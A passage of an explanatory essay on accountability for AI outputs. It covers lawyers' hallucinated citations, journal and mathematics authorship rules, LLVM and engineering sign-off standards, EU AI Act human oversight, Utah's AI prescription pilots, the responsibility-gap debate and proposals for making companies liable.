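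Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The list includes decisions whether or not they led to a penalty, and only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Another 885 American entries involve people representing themselves, some of whom may have been in the position of the cook who had never heard of lupin.

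The penalty also depended on what people said after the mistake came to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. She couldn't give a good reason for the false citations, but she could have explained honestly how they got there, which was the least the courts expected.

### Journals and mathematicians

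After a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept language models as authors, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule. Under that rule, human authors must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody investigates any questions about its accuracy. They should also carefully review anything an AI system produced.

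The committee doesn't require each author to understand every part of a paper. Authors should be able to identify who is responsible for the parts they didn't do themselves, and the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could probably have done this. The rule therefore requires authors to do some checking and to take on real commitments when they sign. It works less well when a model produced the part that nobody understands, because there is no colleague to identify.

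A model may be better than its user at explaining what it wrote. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra where to find the central claims in OpenAI's proof. So inability to explain the work can't be the reason to bar models from authorship. A better reason is that a model has no reputation or career to lose if the work turns out to be wrong, so it cannot answer for an explanation as a person can.

Mathematicians took up the same question in June 2026. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), states that responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". It also states that credit and responsibility belong to people, never to automated systems, and that authors should disclose the tools they used. The International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration. About 60 people had discussed AI at a conference in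 Leiden the previous autumn, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes the long debate over the text that followed.

Authors can take responsibility for the correctness of a proof they don't understand by having a proof checker test it. Alpöge can answer for the Riemann archive's correctness this way, although nobody has read it. But the Leiden Declaration also makes authors responsible for citing the earlier work that a proof depends on. This is much harder, because someone who can't follow an argument can't easily tell whose ideas are in it. If authors can't trace the ideas, they should admit this in the paper. Alper and colleagues suggest that professional organisations could go further and require a human description of the central arguments, which would demand at least some understanding.

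### Defending code and sealing designs

LLVM is a large open-source project that makes tools for translating programs into machine instructions. Volunteers and company employees submit changes, which experienced maintainers review. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. They are "fully accountable" for it and should be able to answer questions about it during the review. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand.

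This comes close to demanding understanding. The baker could not submit her script to LLVM, even if it worked perfectly. The main reason is to protect the maintainers' time. LLVM wants only changes whose benefit outweighs the work of reviewing them, and a contributor who just passes the maintainers' comments on to a model leaves them doing all the thinking. LLVM also bans AI from tasks it has set aside for beginners to learn on. Yet it cites a contribution with a machine-checked proof as an example of good practice, because the proof is strong evidence that the code is correct. Better evidence of correctness can thus let reviewers rely less on the contributor's understanding.

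American engineers have a stricter rule that is much older than language models. They may put their seal on a design only if they were in responsible charge of the work, meaning that they personally directed and controlled it. Under Florida's rules, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the design decisions, such as the choice of materials and methods of analysis, in enough detail to show that they made those decisions and knew enough to make them.

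The 1981 collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people, shows why approving work requires more than signing it. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods. The steel supplier proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. If each walkway put a load P on a rod, the connection under the upper walkway had to support P in the original design and 2P after the change. The engineers' firm approved the drawings without doing this calculation. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, and a court rejected their argument that the connections were somebody else's job.

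An engineer can satisfy the rule while using AI, just as engineers have always used the work of assistants. But if AI produces a complete design from a single request, the engineer has to go through the decisions again before sealing it, which may take up much of the time that AI saved. It makes sense for the rule to be stricter for engineers than for lawyers, because a lawyer's opponent has every reason to look for false citations, whereas people on a hotel walkway depend mostly on the engineer.

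### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act takes another approach in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
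- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its output; and
- stop it.

Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 requires people to understand the system more than each result. The biochemist who knows when to distrust AlphaFold could meet a standard like this, even though she can't explain why it predicts a particular shape. A recruiter might know that a system scores applicants with career breaks too low, and correct for this without knowing how it calculates the scores. The article can ensure that the recruiter has the means to make this correction, but it can't guarantee that a tired recruiter with 300 applications will make it.

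These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system can only choose from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the company's description of the three stages:

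| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or that the system refers to a doctor |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different details, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, and no serious harm to any patient.

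In the first stage, physicians who understand acne check each result. By the third, most patients get a prescription that no physician has seen, and the physicians are really judging the system's record. If a mistake affects one patient and causes no side effect that anybody reports, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it. If the same mistake affects k patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

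1 − 0.9ᵏ

This reaches about 52% for seven patients and 90% for 22. Sampling can therefore find a recurring fault and protect later patients, but it does little for the first ones. For a mild acne cream, that may be an acceptable risk in return for quicker and cheaper treatment.

It is less clearly acceptable for other medicines. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, test AI renewals of existing prescriptions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that a physician must reassess the patient before every refill, since doses may need changing and new drugs may interact with old ones. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state vets each company's safety plan and consults specialists. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription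 refill pilot program in Utah*, which would fall short of Nolla's 95%. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request as of early November.

Utah is considering a law that would draw this line more sharply. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from 24 November. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Checking a sample wouldn't count, and neither would a review by someone with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

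### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible when a system like this makes a mistake. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.

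Since the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought that society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and that stopping was unrealistic.

The argument depends on what people have to predict. Nolla can't predict which patient will get the wrong cream, but it knows from its 95% agreement target that physicians may disagree with one prescription in 20. It chose to prescribe at that rate of disagreement, and the state allowed it to. Nolla and the state can answer for this choice even if nobody can answer for the individual mistake. An airline doesn't know whose suitcase it will lose next, but it knows it will lose some, and we still think someone is responsible for lost luggage.

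This reply is weaker if a system fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. If the company tested it carefully, no one may deserve blame, as with some accidents involving ordinary machines. Matthias also thought that nobody could be *liable*, but that doesn't follow, since the kettle manufacturer pays for faults it didn't predict and couldn't have prevented.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, raises almost the opposite worry, that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a complex system can likewise absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe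 it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts largely blamed the operators, who resembled the cook reading a label that doesn't mention peanuts.

A physician in Utah could end up in a similar position. An expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026) says that once Doctronic's AI decides on its own, the prescription will still name a Doctronic physician as the prescriber. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Doctronic, however, has acknowledged that both the company and its physicians are liable.

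Clinicians may also get more blame for overruling a machine than for making the same mistake without one. Nonalgorithmic reports an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. With no AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. When participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms, the share fell to 48.8%. If juries think like this, radiologists will be safer agreeing with a system unless somebody tells the jury how often it is wrong. In another study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53% against one who had also read it beforehand.

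Elish's point doesn't excuse everyone who relies on AI. It is fair to blame an overseer who had enough time, enough information and the authority to say no. The lawyers in *Mata* had plenty of time and access to legal databases. Someone who has to approve 200 prescriptions an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little for real oversight.

### Making companies answer

If the overseer often has too little control, it seems fairer to hold the companies that build and deploy AI responsible. They can see errors across thousands of users, change the system, and insure themselves, and they make money from it. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal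 rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, without requiring that any employee knew what the chatbot had told him.

Utah's draft would adopt much of this reasoning. If a clinician acted on a wrong output and nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care. The patient could still win by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. The distinction is similar to the one between the cook who ignored a label and the cook who had no warning. For systems that act before a clinician reviews their output, the draft treats all those who control the system as health care providers, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

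The Cicero Institute, a think tank, goes further and wants states to license companies to provide care through AI. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law, would require these companies to carry insurance equivalent to a doctor's. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that a company would start with a two-year provisional licence and move beyond it once its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The insurance would make sure patients could collect damages, but the automatic licence would let a company start treating them before anyone outside it had confirmed that its system was safe.

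A pilot is also too small to show how much liability a company is taking on. If 500 patients use Nolla's system and none suffers serious harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 170. A patient pays Nolla $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year, so a single $1 million judgment would use up a year's payments from nearly 17,000 patients. Acne creams very rarely do that much damage, but for a riskier drug, an insurer would want evidence from at least 50,000 patients without serious harm to be similarly confident that the rate was below one in 17,000. Making the company liable gives it a reason to collect this evidence after the pilot ends.

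Companies can't reasonably pay for everything, though. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, many people left out symptoms that the model needed. A developer could design the model to ask for them, but can't be at fault if a patient conceals something when asked. And if the developer always paid, the cook would have less reason to read the label. Courts already divide damages according to fault. If the cook's share were 70% and the developer's 30%, a $100,000 award would cost her school $70,000 and the developer $30,000.

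Holding someone liable also doesn't explain the mistake. A patient who got the wrong cream from Nolla's system could receive compensation and still want to know why he got it. A physician could look at his skin and explain why the cream was wrong for him, what he should use instead and whether the damage will heal, but perhaps nobody could explain why the system chose it. Most patients would care more about the physician's explanation. The company, however, needs to know why the system chose the cream, or at least have a reliable fix, before it can assure the next patient that the mistake won't happen again.
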